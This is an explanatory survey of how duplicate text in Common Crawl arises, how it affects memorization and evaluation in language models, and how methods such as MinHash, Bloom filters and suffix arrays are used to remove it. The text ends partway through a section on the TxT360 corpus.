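# Deduplication of Common Crawl text and its effect on memorization in language models

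## Duplicate text in Common Crawl data and why it matters

Deduplication is the removal of repeated text from a collection of documents. It matters for language models, which learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text, because they tend to reproduce word for word the passages that appear often in their training data. Developers take much of that data from the web, where the same passages occur many times. The usual source is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies web pages and gives the copies away.

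### From crawl to training corpus

Common Crawl publishes its copies of web pages in periodic releases called snapshots. The August 2026 snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages fetched over two weeks, or 360 TiB of uncompressed data (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). In each snapshot, WARC files contain the pages as the servers sent them, including the HTML code. WET files contain only the text that Common Crawl's software extracted from those pages, so they are much smaller (5.84 TiB compressed in August 2026, compared with 84.78 TiB for the WARC files). WAT files contain metadata.

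Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, found that most of the text extracted from Common Crawl was gibberish, menus, error messages and duplicates. They cleaned it to produce C4, the "Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus", which was used to train many later models.

Most projects follow much the same steps: extract the text, keep the wanted language, discard poor pages and remove duplicates. In *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024) started from 63.4 billion pages in 21 snapshots. About 2.7 billion of those were in Japanese, and 646 million passed the quality rules. Deduplication then left 186 million, removing more than two-thirds of the pages that had passed.

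The choice of extraction tool also affects how much repetition enters a dataset. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that stripping only the HTML markup yielded about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per crawl, while Trafilatura, a tool that tries to keep only a page's main text, yielded 45 billion. Much of the difference is presumably menus and footers, which recur on every page of a site.

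### Where the repeats come from

Some duplicates arise because the crawler returns to pages it has already copied. Common Crawl (2026) explained in July that its software estimates how fast each page changes and visits slowly changing pages less and less often. This limits the repetition, but only 0.7 billion of the addresses in the August 2026 snapshot were new to the archive, so roughly two-thirds of the pages had been captured before. If a page's text has not changed since the previous visit, the new copy is an exact duplicate, meaning a document or passage that occurs elsewhere in the corpus character for character.

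Duplicates accumulate over the years. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of state-media articles from Common Crawl. Keeping only the latest copy at each web address reduced the English part from 79 million articles to 21 million. State-media articles tend not to change after publication, which makes them an extreme case, but not an isolated one. In *CuraWeb* (2026), a corpus that spans the snapshots of 2013 to 2024, exact matching alone reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

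Corpus builders can find more duplication than Common Crawl's own statistics show because they measure it differently. Common Crawl compares fingerprints of page contents between monthly archives and finds tiny overlaps, about the size of the 1% error in the estimate. Each fingerprint covers the page as the server sent it, including its code, so a new advert or timestamp is enough to change it. Corpus builders usually compare the extracted text, which can be identical in two such copies. They also compare dozens of archives at once rather than two.

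When someone edits a page between crawls, the copies become near-duplicates, which are documents that match except for small differences such as names, dates or formatting. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes a language model whose web data came from 99 snapshots, gives the example of a staff list that changes slightly from year to year. Small groups of near-duplicates in that corpus were typically versions of a single page that had been updated over time.

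Websites themselves also produce thousands of near-duplicates. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, the starting point for much of the later work, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found many templated shop and travel pages in C4. Two pages offering Condor flights, one from Halifax to Basel and the other from Maui to Dubrovnik, differ only in the places, a month and the number of flights a week. SpotHero, a parking service, has a page for each restaurant a driver might want to park near. A notice inviting visitors to download a wallpaper occurs 40,340 times. All 4,883 documents that one site contributed to C4 were near-duplicates.

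News, by contrast, repeats because agencies sell the same article to many outlets. Lee and colleagues show a Reuters report on motorcycling in Southeast Asia that appears once with its plain dateline and once after a photo caption, and a New York story that opens with "MINEOLA, N.Y." in one copy and "(AP)" in the other. Some news sites also duplicate their own pages. Pages from the film site Screen Rant appear in the data under what look like its development and file-server addresses, and around nine in ten of those pages had a near-duplicate.

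Some duplicate text was never meant as content. Companies put the same disclaimers and terms and conditions on many sites, and these filled most of the groups of 1,000 or more near-duplicates in *K2-V2*. Licences recur for the same legal reasons. *CMASS* (2026) lists the largest groups of exact duplicates in ClimbMix, a public training set, and they are mostly boilerplate and extraction failures. The largest is a "Fingerprint" box from Elsevier's research portal with an empty title field, apparently because the crawler captured the page template but missed the content. Another group lower on the list has the same visible text but differs by one byte of white space, so an exact comparison treats the two as unrelated. Very short documents are the worst affected, with 19.68% of those under 32 tokens having an exact duplicate.

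### What repetition does to a model

The main worry is verbatim memorization, a model's ability to output a long passage of its training data word for word. The standard test, as Stanford AI Lab describes it, is to give the model the opening tokens of a passage and check whether its continuation matches any training text. Lee and colleagues counted text as copied if it matched at least 50 tokens in a row. By that measure, a model trained on the original C4 copied more than 1% of the text it generated without a prompt.

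A match between a model's output and its training data is good evidence of memorization but not proof. The Stanford researchers found that a model called Pythia completed a list of medical abbreviations exactly as it appeared in a document that occurred only once in the training data. An earlier version of the model, saved before training had reached that document, produced the same words, so the list was predictable without being memorized. When the researchers inserted chosen passages into training at controlled rates, they found that a model needs a fair number of repetitions before it memorizes a passage, so removing duplicates is a plausible way to reduce memorization.

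Membership inference is a related test for whether a given text was in a model's training data, based on the model's output probabilities. Training on a text can detectably change those probabilities even if the model would never write the text out, so the two tests can give different results for the same document.

Much memorized text is harmless, and most of the copied passages Lee and colleagues examined were advertising. But some of it raises privacy problems. Earlier work by Carlini and colleagues drew attention to the extraction of valid phone numbers and chat usernames from language models, and people who put such details on a public page may not expect them to appear in an unrelated conversation. Copyright holders have a more direct complaint. When The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it attached a 127-page exhibit in which GPT-4 reproduced long stretches of Times articles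 when given their opening sentences.

Training on duplicates also wastes computing time. When Lee and colleagues removed near-duplicate documents from C4, training on it took about 126 hours instead of 131. Deduplication could save far more time on a corpus like CuraWeb, where more than three-quarters of the documents are surplus copies.

The last problem is that duplicates can distort evaluation. Developers hold back part of a corpus as a validation set and judge the model by how well it predicts this supposedly unseen text. If the training part contains a near-copy, the model has in effect been trained on the answer. Lee and colleagues checked two published models for this effect using perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). Transformer-XL scored 10.11 on validation texts with a near-duplicate in its training data and 23.58 on those without. The larger of two versions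 of Grover, a news-writing model, scored 7.68 and 9.45. Some of that gap may exist because duplicated text is formulaic and easy to predict anyway, but a developer who looked only at the overall score would still overestimate how well the model predicts unseen text. Benchmark test examples can also leak into training data. An analysis of C4 by Dodge and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues cite, found up to 14.4% of the test examples for various standard tasks in the corpus.

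### How much Lee and colleagues found

Lee and colleagues examined four English datasets. Two of them, C4 and RealNews, came from Common Crawl. RealNews is a news collection that Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built to train Grover (*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, 2019). The other two were LM1B, a benchmark of single news sentences, and the English part of Wiki-40B, a collection of cleaned Wikipedia text.

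They ran two searches on each. In the first, they looked for near-duplicate documents with MinHash, a method that estimates overlap from short signatures, and confirmed a pair only if turning one document into the other required changing less than a fifth of the tokens. In the second, they used a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the text, to find passages of at least 50 tokens that are repeated verbatim.

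| Dataset | Training documents that are near-duplicates | Training tokens inside repeated 50-token passages | Validation documents with a near-duplicate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% | 4.60% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% | 14.35% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% | 4.92% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 2.76% | 0.72% |

One of the first two columns counts documents and the other counts tokens. The results still overlap heavily, and 77% of the documents that the near-duplicate search removed from C4 also contained at least one repeated 50-token passage. LM1B is the exception because nine in ten of its entries are shorter than 50 tokens, so the search for repeated passages could not match them.

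Repetition in C4 is uneven in a way that averages don't show. Most groups of near-duplicates (1.8 million) are pairs, but 280 groups have more than 5,000 members, and the largest has 250,933. One 61-word passage of filler about wedding decorations ("believe me, brilliant ideas would be perfect if it can be applied") occurs 61,036 times in the training data and 61 times in the validation set.

The 3.04% figure for C4 differs from the paper's table of dataset sizes, where near-deduplication cuts C4 from 364.87 million documents to 350.48 million, or by 3.9%. The evidence therefore supports only a range of about three to four percent. An abstract of the same paper on Google's research site, listed under Nystrom, Zhang and colleagues (2022), gives 1.68%, but it is a draft with "TODO" in place of one result, and the final version replaces it.

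### Why the earlier cleaning missed them

Both Common Crawl datasets had been deduplicated before Lee and colleagues analyzed them. The duplicates that remained were mostly a result of how that earlier deduplication worked.

Raffel and colleagues describe a rule that kept only one copy of any three-sentence span in C4. Lee and colleagues instead say that the procedure computed a hash of each paragraph, a short code that changes if any character changes, and deleted paragraphs whose hashes had already appeared. Either rule would miss the Condor pages, since every sentence in them has a place, a date or a number that varies. The SpotHero pages share three complete sentences in a row, so a strict three-sentence rule should have caught them, but they are still in C4. Paragraph hashing explains this, because the restaurant's name elsewhere in the paragraph gives each page's paragraph a different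 hash. It probably explains the wedding text as well. The repeated part begins in the middle of a sentence, and if the words before it varied from page to page, no two paragraphs matched.

RealNews used a cruder method, which fingerprinted only the first 100 characters of each article and dropped any article whose fingerprint had already occurred. A photo caption or an agency's initials at the top changes the fingerprint, and the two copies of the Reuters motorcycle story differ in this way. The builders also dropped repeated web addresses, which should have removed most copies created when the crawler revisited a page. The 13.63% that remained is therefore probably mainly syndicated articles and mirror sites, where the same text appears at different addresses.

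### One snapshot against many

C4's share is low beside the figures for CuraWeb or the Japanese corpus, and part of the reason is that C4 comes from a single snapshot. Raffel and colleagues used only the text from April 2019, so copies of a page from later crawls had no way in. (RealNews, by comparison, draws on crawls from December 2016 to March 2019.)

Even a single snapshot can contain many duplicates. The Portuguese project deduplicated each crawl separately and still removed 40% of the remaining pages on average. The languages and settings differ, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but those differences alone do not explain a gap between 40% and 3%. The more likely reason is that C4 had already lost its easy duplicates and a lot of boilerplate, because its cleaning rules removed pages with fewer than five sentences and lines that did not end in punctuation. Lee and colleagues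 counted only the duplicates that were left, so their 3.04% is a poor measure of how repetitive a raw snapshot is.

The Japanese corpus shows how duplicates accumulate across snapshots. Okazaki and colleagues combined crawls from 2020 to 2023 and tuned their search to find pairs of pages with about 90% overlap. Under 40% of the pages collected before February 2023 counted as non-duplicates, and under 20% of those from around 2020. The share is lower for older pages because the researchers kept the more recent page whenever two matched, and a page from 2020 could match copies from nearly three years of later crawls. The difference is therefore not evidence that the web was more repetitive in 2020.

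## How duplicates are found

The most reliable way to find duplicates is to compare every document with every other one, but the work grows with the square of the number of documents. Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tried this on 3 million Common Crawl pages in *FOLD*, and it took five days on a 32-core machine. At that speed, comparing all 365 million documents in C4 would take about 200 years. Practical methods therefore skip nearly all the comparisons. They differ in which duplicates they miss as a result and what they delete by mistake.

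### Hashes and Bloom filters

The method that needs the least computation is to hash each whole document and keep one document per hash. A program reads every text once and then only has to sort the hashes. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, used this step first on web text from 104 snapshots, reducing 38.7 billion documents to 12.7 billion. MinHash would have found the same exact copies, but far more slowly.

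Wrong deletions are very unlikely if the hash is long enough. The Olmo team used 128 bits, which puts the odds of an accidental match among 38.7 billion different documents at about 2 in a billion billion. With 64 bits, there would be about 40 such matches. The method's main weakness is that it misses copies that differ by even one byte, because they have different hashes.

Hashing paragraphs or lines instead of whole documents catches a copied paragraph on an otherwise new page. It still misses templated text, such as the SpotHero pages left in C4, and deleting repeated lines can leave gaps in a page's text. Simplifying the text before hashing helps a little. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that treated every number as 0 when looking for repeated lines. This matches notices that differ only in a price or a year, but not notices that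 name different cities.

Storing a hash for every paragraph of a large corpus takes a lot of memory, and a Bloom filter needs less. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each new text, several hash functions pick out positions in the row. If the bits at those positions are already all 1, the program treats the text as a repeat and drops it. Otherwise it sets them to 1 and keeps the text.

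A Bloom filter never misses an exact duplicate, because a repeated text always maps to bits that are already 1. But other texts may have already set all the bits that a new text maps to, and then the program deletes a text that occurred only once, leaving no record of the mistake. Limiting that risk to one in 100,000 takes about 24 bits per text, provided the number of texts stays within what the developer planned for. Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026) found in *PUFFER* that wrong matches increased once they loaded a filter beyond its planned capacity, which is easy to do when the final size of the corpus is unknown.

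### MinHash

To find near-duplicates, a program must measure how much two documents overlap. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity over sequences of five consecutive words, which is the number of sequences that both documents contain divided by the number that occur in either. A 100-word text has 96 such sequences. Changing one word in the middle breaks five of them and creates five new ones, so the two versions share 91 of 101 and have a similarity of 0.90. Two scattered changes lower it to 0.81, and three lower it to 0.73.

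MinHash estimates this number without comparing the texts directly. Lee and colleagues give the procedure in an appendix:

1. Split each document at the spaces and hash every run of five words, so that the document becomes a set of numbers.
2. Put the whole set through 9,000 further hash functions and keep the lowest result from each. These 9,000 minimums are the document's signature.
3. Divide the signature into r groups of b hashes (here 450 groups of 20) and combine each group into a single value.
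4. Treat two documents as a candidate pair if they have the same value in at least one group.
5. Check each candidate pair by computing its actual Jaccard similarity. If that is above 0.8, compute the edit similarity as well, which is 1 minus the number of token edits that turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. A pair that scores above 0.8 on both counts as a duplicate.
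6. Link the duplicates into clusters and keep one document from each.

(The main text of the paper describes the signature differently, as the smallest hashes in the document's set. The formula below fits the version in the appendix.)

The signature works because a hash function puts the word sequences in an effectively random order. Each sequence that occurs in either document is therefore equally likely to have the lowest hash value. The two documents' minimums match exactly when both documents contain the sequence with the lowest value, so the probability of a match is the Jaccard similarity, s.

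The formula for candidate pairs follows from this. All b hashes in a group agree with probability s^b, so a given group fails to match with probability 1 − s^b, and all r groups fail with probability (1 − s^b)^r. The chance that a pair becomes a candidate is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − s^b)^r

Larger groups make an accidental match less likely, and more groups give similar documents more chances to match. The table compares the setting Lee and colleagues used with the one Penedo and colleagues used, which requires much less computation.

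| Jaccard similarity of the pair | 450 groups of 20 (9,000 hashes) | 14 groups of 8 (112 hashes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% | 92% |
| 0.75 | 76% | 77% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 21% |

Both settings catch about three-quarters of pairs with a similarity of 0.75. The one that computes 80 times fewer hashes has a more gradual cut-off around that point. It misses 8% of the pairs at 0.8 and flags more than half of those at 0.7 as possible duplicates.

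The effect of the extra candidates depends on step 5. If the program checks each pair, a false candidate only adds computing time. Penedo and colleagues skipped this check and counted any two documents with a matching group as duplicates, so they removed one document from many pairs with a similarity of 0.7 or even 0.6. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes the same rule but with 9,000 hashes, so few pairs with such low similarity would match.

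A halfway option is to check candidate pairs by comparing their signatures instead of their texts. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) did this with 112 hashes and accepted pairs with an estimated similarity above 0.8. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) gives the standard error of this estimate as the square root of s(1 − s)/k, where s is the true similarity and k is the number of hashes. For 112 hashes and a similarity of 0.8, the error is about 0.04, so some pairs with a true similarity of 0.76 will pass and some at 0.84 will fail.

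MinHash misses a smaller share of duplicates overall than it does near the similarity threshold, because many duplicates are far more alike than the threshold requires. Bore and colleagues compared every pair among 3 million pages, which took five days. On the same pages, a standard MinHash pipeline took two hours and found 92% of the pairs with an estimated similarity of at least 0.7.

Lee and colleagues checked for missed duplicates differently, by plotting the similarities of all candidate pairs under two settings. The number of pairs fell off at about the same similarity in both, so they concluded that they were catching most of the near-duplicates above their threshold. This check is weaker than an exhaustive comparison because it covers only pairs that MinHash had already proposed.

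One of the paper's examples is hard to reconcile with the procedure. Nine word edits turn one of the two Condor adverts into the other, an edit similarity of 0.81. But each changed word breaks up to five sequences, and the adverts as printed share only 19 of 66 sequences, a Jaccard similarity of 0.29. A pair with that Jaccard similarity has less than a one in 100 million chance of becoming a candidate, yet the paper lists it among the near-duplicates that MinHash found. Perhaps the full pages had more text in common, or the search was looser than the appendix describes.

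Splitting the corpus saves more computing time but misses some duplicates in a way the formula doesn't cover. *Olmo 3* divided its 12.7 billion documents into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each part separately. If documents were assigned at random, only about 3% of near-duplicate pairs ended up in the same part, so most texts with just two copies kept both. A text with thousands of copies was still reduced to at most 32, one per part.

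### How clusters join unlike documents

The clustering in step 6 can delete documents that are not near-duplicates of the one it keeps. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C don't match. If each matching pair has a similarity of exactly 0.8, the similarity between A and C can be as low as 0.6, and a longer chain can end in a document that shares nothing with the first. A staff list that changes a little each year could form such a chain. The program would then keep one year's list and delete the others, including lists of mostly different people.

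*Olmo 3* dealt with this by checking similarities again inside each cluster. It compared every pair in clusters of fewer than 500 documents. For larger clusters, it used a stricter MinHash setting, with 200 groups of 31 hashes, which matches a pair with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 only about 18% of the time.

When several documents have the same value in a group, Yang and colleagues' program keeps the first and deletes the rest, without building clusters. This avoids the enormous clusters that common boilerplate would otherwise create, but chains can still occur. The program can delete document B because it matches document A, and document C because it matches B, even though B is no longer in the corpus.

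Deduplication also requires choosing which copy to keep. Penedo and colleagues picked one at random, *Olmo 3* kept the most recent, and *SomaliWeb v1* kept the longest.

### Suffix arrays

MinHash compares whole documents, so it misses a passage that two otherwise different documents share. Two 1,000-word articles with one 100-word paragraph in common have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.05. The similarity is also low when a long page contains the whole of a short one. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, tested for such overlap after running MinHash and found that about 6% of 2,944 sampled documents were at least half contained in the training data.

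Lee and colleagues use a suffix array to find repeated passages wherever they occur. They first join all the documents into one long text. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end, so "banana" has six: banana, anana, nana, ana, na and a. In alphabetical order they are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. The array stores only their starting positions, in that order: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3.

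Sorting places suffixes that begin alike next to each other. In the example, "ana" and "anana" are neighbours, which shows that "ana" occurs at positions 4 and 2. To find every repeated passage in a corpus, the program goes through the array once and checks whether each suffix shares its first 50 tokens with the next. If it does, the program deletes the passage from one of the documents and keeps the rest of that document.

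The threshold of 50 tokens is deliberately cautious. Lee and colleagues measured how often sequences of different lengths recur within a dataset. Matches shorter than 10 tokens were common, as expected of ordinary phrases, and beyond that length the frequency levelled off. They then inspected matches of 25 tokens by hand, found none that looked like coincidence, and doubled that length to set the threshold. Their experiments show that a repeat of 50 tokens is almost never an accident, but they don't show that shorter repeats are harmless.

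Building the array for C4 took just under 12 hours on a machine with 96 cores and 768 GB of memory, or about 1,000 hours of processor time. Finding and removing the repeats took less than another hour. At 8 bytes per token, the array took up 1.5 TB, but the program can read it from disk, so only the 350 GB dataset has to fit in memory. Lee and colleagues report that MinHash used 41.5 kWh on C4, under 1% of the electricity they estimate for training their 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same data.

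Cutting passages out of documents, rather than removing whole documents, can leave text on either side of a cut that no longer fits together, and several cuts close together can leave stray fragments between them. *Olmo 3* searches for repeats of at least 500 bytes (roughly 100 tokens). To limit stray fragments, it removes an entire stretch of text, including the unique parts, if the stretch begins and ends with repeated passages and such passages make up at least 80% of it.

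Lee and colleagues also point out that attributions often recur across documents, so deduplication might delete only the attribution, and a model would learn the content without its source. They did not measure how often this happens.

The method also misses any text shorter than 50 tokens, such as most of LM1B's sentences, however often it occurs. It misses longer texts too if their copies differ so often that they share no run of 50 tokens. The longest run shared by the two Condor adverts, for example, is 13 words.

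### Where the two methods overlap

The suffix array also found repeats in 77% of the C4 documents that MinHash removed. The other 23% were presumably short pages, or templates with a name or number every few words. Developers who can run both methods have reason to, since MinHash removes template pages whole and the suffix array then removes boilerplate from pages that are otherwise unique.

Adding a method that takes less computation can also help. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), models scored better when their training data was deduplicated with both MinHash and a Bloom filter than with MinHash alone.

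MinHash and suffix arrays still miss some duplicates when used together. Suppose two long, different articles contain the same paragraph, but an editor has changed a word in every sentence of one copy. The paragraph is now a fuzzy duplicate, a passage that matches another except for some changed, inserted or reordered tokens. MinHash doesn't match the articles because they differ too much overall, and the changed words break up the long identical runs that a suffix array could find. A model may still learn the passage from the two copies together.

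### Embeddings for paraphrases

Paraphrases are even harder to detect. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* credits MinHash with catching lightly paraphrased text, but this works only when long stretches are unchanged. If a writer replaces every fifth word, no five-word sequence from the original remains, so the Jaccard similarity is zero.

Embedding-based methods compare documents by meaning instead of wording. A trained model converts each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that documents with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program then finds documents whose embeddings are close together and removes some of them. SemDeDup (Abbas et al., 2023) and D4 (Tirumala et al., 2023) are the standard examples.

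Embedding-based deduplication takes the most computation because a neural network has to process every document. It also makes different mistakes from word-based methods. If two reporters write independent accounts of the same match, a program that judges by meaning could discard one of them although neither copied a sentence. Losing that account has little obvious benefit for reducing verbatim memorization. Bore et al. and Yang et al. both treat embedding-based deduplication as an addition to word-based methods, not a replacement.

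### Corpora that keep growing

All these procedures were designed for a corpus that is complete when the work starts. But Common Crawl keeps publishing snapshots, and a developer who adds one has to check it against everything collected before. Repeating the whole search each time is wasteful, and two systems from 2026 avoid it in different ways.

Bore and colleagues observed that MinHash groups fill up as a corpus grows, so each new document must be compared with more candidates. On LM1B, the standard pipeline slowed from 7,823 documents a second to 139 after processing 30 million. Their system, FOLD, stores documents in a graph that links each one to others that resemble it. To check a new document, FOLD follows these links towards the most similar documents and stops after a fixed amount of searching, regardless of the corpus's size.

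Ordinary MinHash scores guide this search poorly. Most documents have almost nothing in common, so their scores tie and the program has no basis for choosing which link to follow. With plain MinHash scores, the graph search found only 10% of the duplicates in LM1B that the standard pipeline had found. Bore and colleagues therefore convert each signature into a row of 4,096 bits, in which each of the 112 hashes sets one bit, and compare the rows instead. Different hashes sometimes set the same bit, and these collisions break the ties but are far too rare to make unrelated documents look like duplicates.

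With this change, FOLD found between 94% and 97% of the duplicates that the standard pipeline found in four datasets of about 30 million documents. Since that pipeline had missed 8% of duplicates in the exhaustive comparison, FOLD's share of all duplicates may be nearer 90%. FOLD processed around 570 Common Crawl pages a second, and its speed stayed almost constant up to 50 million pages. At that rate, one machine would need about six weeks to process the 2.14 billion pages of the August 2026 snapshot, or about a week if filtering first removed as large a share as it did for *Olmo 3*.

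Memory is a bigger obstacle, because the graph has to stay in it. Yang and colleagues could not test FOLD because its code was not yet public, so they built a similar graph. It exceeded their 900 GiB memory limit before reaching 450 million documents. Their own system, PUFFER, keeps ordinary MinHash groups and stores the group values in sorted files on disk, at 128 bytes per document. A new document counts as a duplicate if any of its values is already in the files. Building and searching the files for a billion documents took 1.75 hours, excluding the time to compute the signatures.

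Yang and colleagues tested PUFFER on 2.5 billion real documents, fed in as 100 equal batches. It removed about 2% of the first batch and about 40% of the last. Later batches lost more because there was more earlier text for them to match, not because they were more repetitive internally.

PUFFER also lets a developer withdraw a dataset from the files, for instance after a licensing complaint. This takes between a few milliseconds and about six minutes per group. Withdrawal affects only future checks, so a page that was rejected earlier because the withdrawn dataset contained a copy stays out of the corpus unless the developer reprocesses the affected batches.

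## Deciding how much to remove

After finding the duplicates, a developer has to decide which to delete. Corpus builders disagree about this more than about how to find them. Some published corpora keep one copy of each page, while others still consist mostly of duplicates.

### The main choices

The amount removed depends most on whether a program compares pages within each snapshot or across all of them. If it compares them only within each snapshot, a page that Common Crawl copied in 50 snapshots can stay in the corpus 50 times. Comparing all snapshots at once leaves only one copy but takes far more computation. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes a compromise in which the team split its data into 100 parts, each containing a hundredth of every snapshot, and searched each part separately for duplicates. To catch pages that the crawler had revisited, the team also listed the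 web addresses it had kept from each part and removed pages with those addresses from later parts.

In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) looked for near-duplicates across all 99 of their snapshots because they wanted as much unique text as possible for long training runs. Some builders also search for duplicates beyond Common Crawl. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023), which describes a cleaned version of the mixed-source corpus RedPajama, explains that most projects deduplicate each source separately to save effort, which leaves any overlap between sources in place.

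Deduplication can remove whole documents or only the repeated passages. The RefinedWeb team compared these options by training models with 1 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each and averaging their scores on three benchmarks. The average was 43.5 without deduplication, 46.6 after removing near-duplicate documents with MinHash, and 47.2 after cutting repeated passages. Deleting the documents that contained such passages scored 47.8 or 48.0, depending on the rule, but would have left too little text for a corpus of 5 trillion tokens. The team therefore ran MinHash and then cut passages, which scored 47.1. Differences of less than a point may be chance, but every method beat no deduplication by at least 3 points.

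The team also tried masking, in which the model reads a repeated passage but is not trained to predict it. Masking scored lowest of the methods, at 45.8, though it is an appealing way to limit memorization.

The choice of which copy to keep matters mainly for near-duplicates, since exact duplicates differ only in their recorded date and address. *WanJuan-CC* (2024), an English corpus, gives priority to the newest snapshot. In TxT360, the web corpus described in *K2-V2*, copies from curated sources such as Wikipedia took priority over copies from Common Crawl, and otherwise newer copies took priority over older ones.

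Deduplication also reveals how many copies of each document existed, but most dataset builders discard these counts. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese web text, uses them to weight each document so that developers can repeat widely copied texts during training. It caps the weight of very large clusters of copies because they are usually spam or boilerplate.

The search method seems to matter less, at least for benchmark scores. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared a Bloom filter adapted to catch near-duplicates with a combination of MinHash and suffix arrays. The resulting models' average scores across 22 tasks differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. They chose the Bloom filter for their corpus, DCLM-Baseline, because it scales more easily to datasets above 10 TB.

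| Corpus and source | Method | Scope | Removed or left | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* | MinHash, then suffix array | 100 parts, plus repeated addresses across parts | About 50% of tokens removed | Duplicates favour memorization over generalization |
| SlimPajama, *SlimPajama-DC* | MinHash | All sources together | 49% removed, according to *Mix, MinHash, and Match* | Separate searches miss overlap between sources |
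| FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues | MinHash | Each of 96 snapshots separately | 44% of tokens removed | Better benchmark scores than a search across snapshots |
| DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues | Bloom filter | Separate parts | 3.8 trillion tokens left, about 1.0 trillion unique, by Su and colleagues' estimate | Easier to scale, with similar scores |
| Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues | Near-duplicate search, then exact passages | All 99 snapshots for near-duplicates, eighths of a snapshot for passages | 4.4 trillion unique tokens left | Long training runs need unique text |
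| TxT360, *K2-V2* | Bloom filter, then MinHash | 99 snapshots plus curated sources | About 17% of documents removed as exact duplicates, then most of the rest | Control over what the model sees repeatedly |
| *Olmo 3* | Hashes, MinHash, then suffix array | All 104 snapshots for exact copies, 32 parts for near-duplicates, 56 for passages | 66% of documents removed, then 24% of the rest | Each step catches subtler repetition |
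| AraMix, *Mix, MinHash, and Match* | MinHash | Seven public Arabic corpora together | 41% of tokens removed | Research groups crawl the same pages |
| *Fine PT-PT Web* | MinHash | Each collection separately | 41 billion tokens left | Stored weights allow repetition later |

The percentages removed are a poor guide to how thoroughly each builder deduplicated, because some count tokens and others count documents, and earlier filtering changes how much there is to remove. The scope of deduplication is a better guide to how many copies remain.

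### Why FineWeb kept duplicates across snapshots

Penedo and colleagues expected deduplication across all snapshots to give the best results. They started with 36 trillion tokens and ran MinHash from the newest snapshot back to the oldest, deleting any page that matched one they had already kept. The oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text, and 4 trillion tokens remained overall.

To judge the result, they trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on random samples of 350 billion tokens and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and common-sense reasoning. Models trained on the globally deduplicated text scored only slightly higher than those trained on text with no deduplication, and far lower than those trained on RefinedWeb.

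They then examined a single snapshot from 2013. The global search had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on this and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text scored better. The kept text contained more adverts, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

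Deduplication kept a page from 2013 only if it found nothing similar in a later snapshot. Pages that people maintain tend to reappear for years, so their 2013 copies were deleted, while spam that soon disappeared from the web was kept because it had no later match.

When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each snapshot separately, 20 trillion tokens remained, and a model trained on this data matched one trained on RefinedWeb. They hypothesize that most of the benefit comes from shrinking clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100, roughly the number of snapshots, can hurt performance. This method gives a page that stays online for ten years far more weight than one that lasts a month, which works as a crude quality filter.

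They also tried four lighter ways of removing the remaining duplicates across snapshots, and all four lowered the scores. Even keeping just one page per web address removed 71.5% of the tokens.

Removing duplicates across snapshots does not always hurt a model. RefinedWeb removed many of them, and its model scored as well as the one trained on FineWeb's separately deduplicated snapshots. Applying RefinedWeb's deduplication to four existing corpora also raised scores each time, by amounts ranging from 0.2 points on C4 to 2.9 on a version of the web corpus OSCAR that still contained its duplicates. The FineWeb result may be due as much to the junk that its early filters let through as to deduplication.

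The experiment's size is another problem, which Penedo and colleagues raise. They simulated an extreme corpus of 100 identical snapshots totaling 20 trillion tokens. A random sample of 350 billion tokens from it would contain fewer than two copies of each document on average, whereas a training run on 15 trillion tokens would include 75. So the experiment is decent evidence that light repetition of long-lived pages does not harm benchmark scores, but it provides little evidence of what happens when a model is trained on the same pages dozens of times.

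Su and colleagues built Nemotron-CC for long training runs. Training on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, would take about 15 passes over the unique text in DCLM-Baseline but only three or four over that in Nemotron-CC. They cite Muennighoff and colleagues, who found diminishing returns after four passes over the training data. Su and colleagues' model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, averaged 64.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 64.2 for the Llama 3.1 model of the same size. But they also changed the quality filters and added 1.9 trillion tokens of machine-written text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of deduplication.

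### TxT360: remove the copies, then repeat on purpose

The TxT360 team also treats a page's persistence across snapshots as a sign of quality. But it removed duplicates across all 99 snapshots and then chose which documents to repeat, so that the number of copies in the crawl would not determine how often a model trains on a page.

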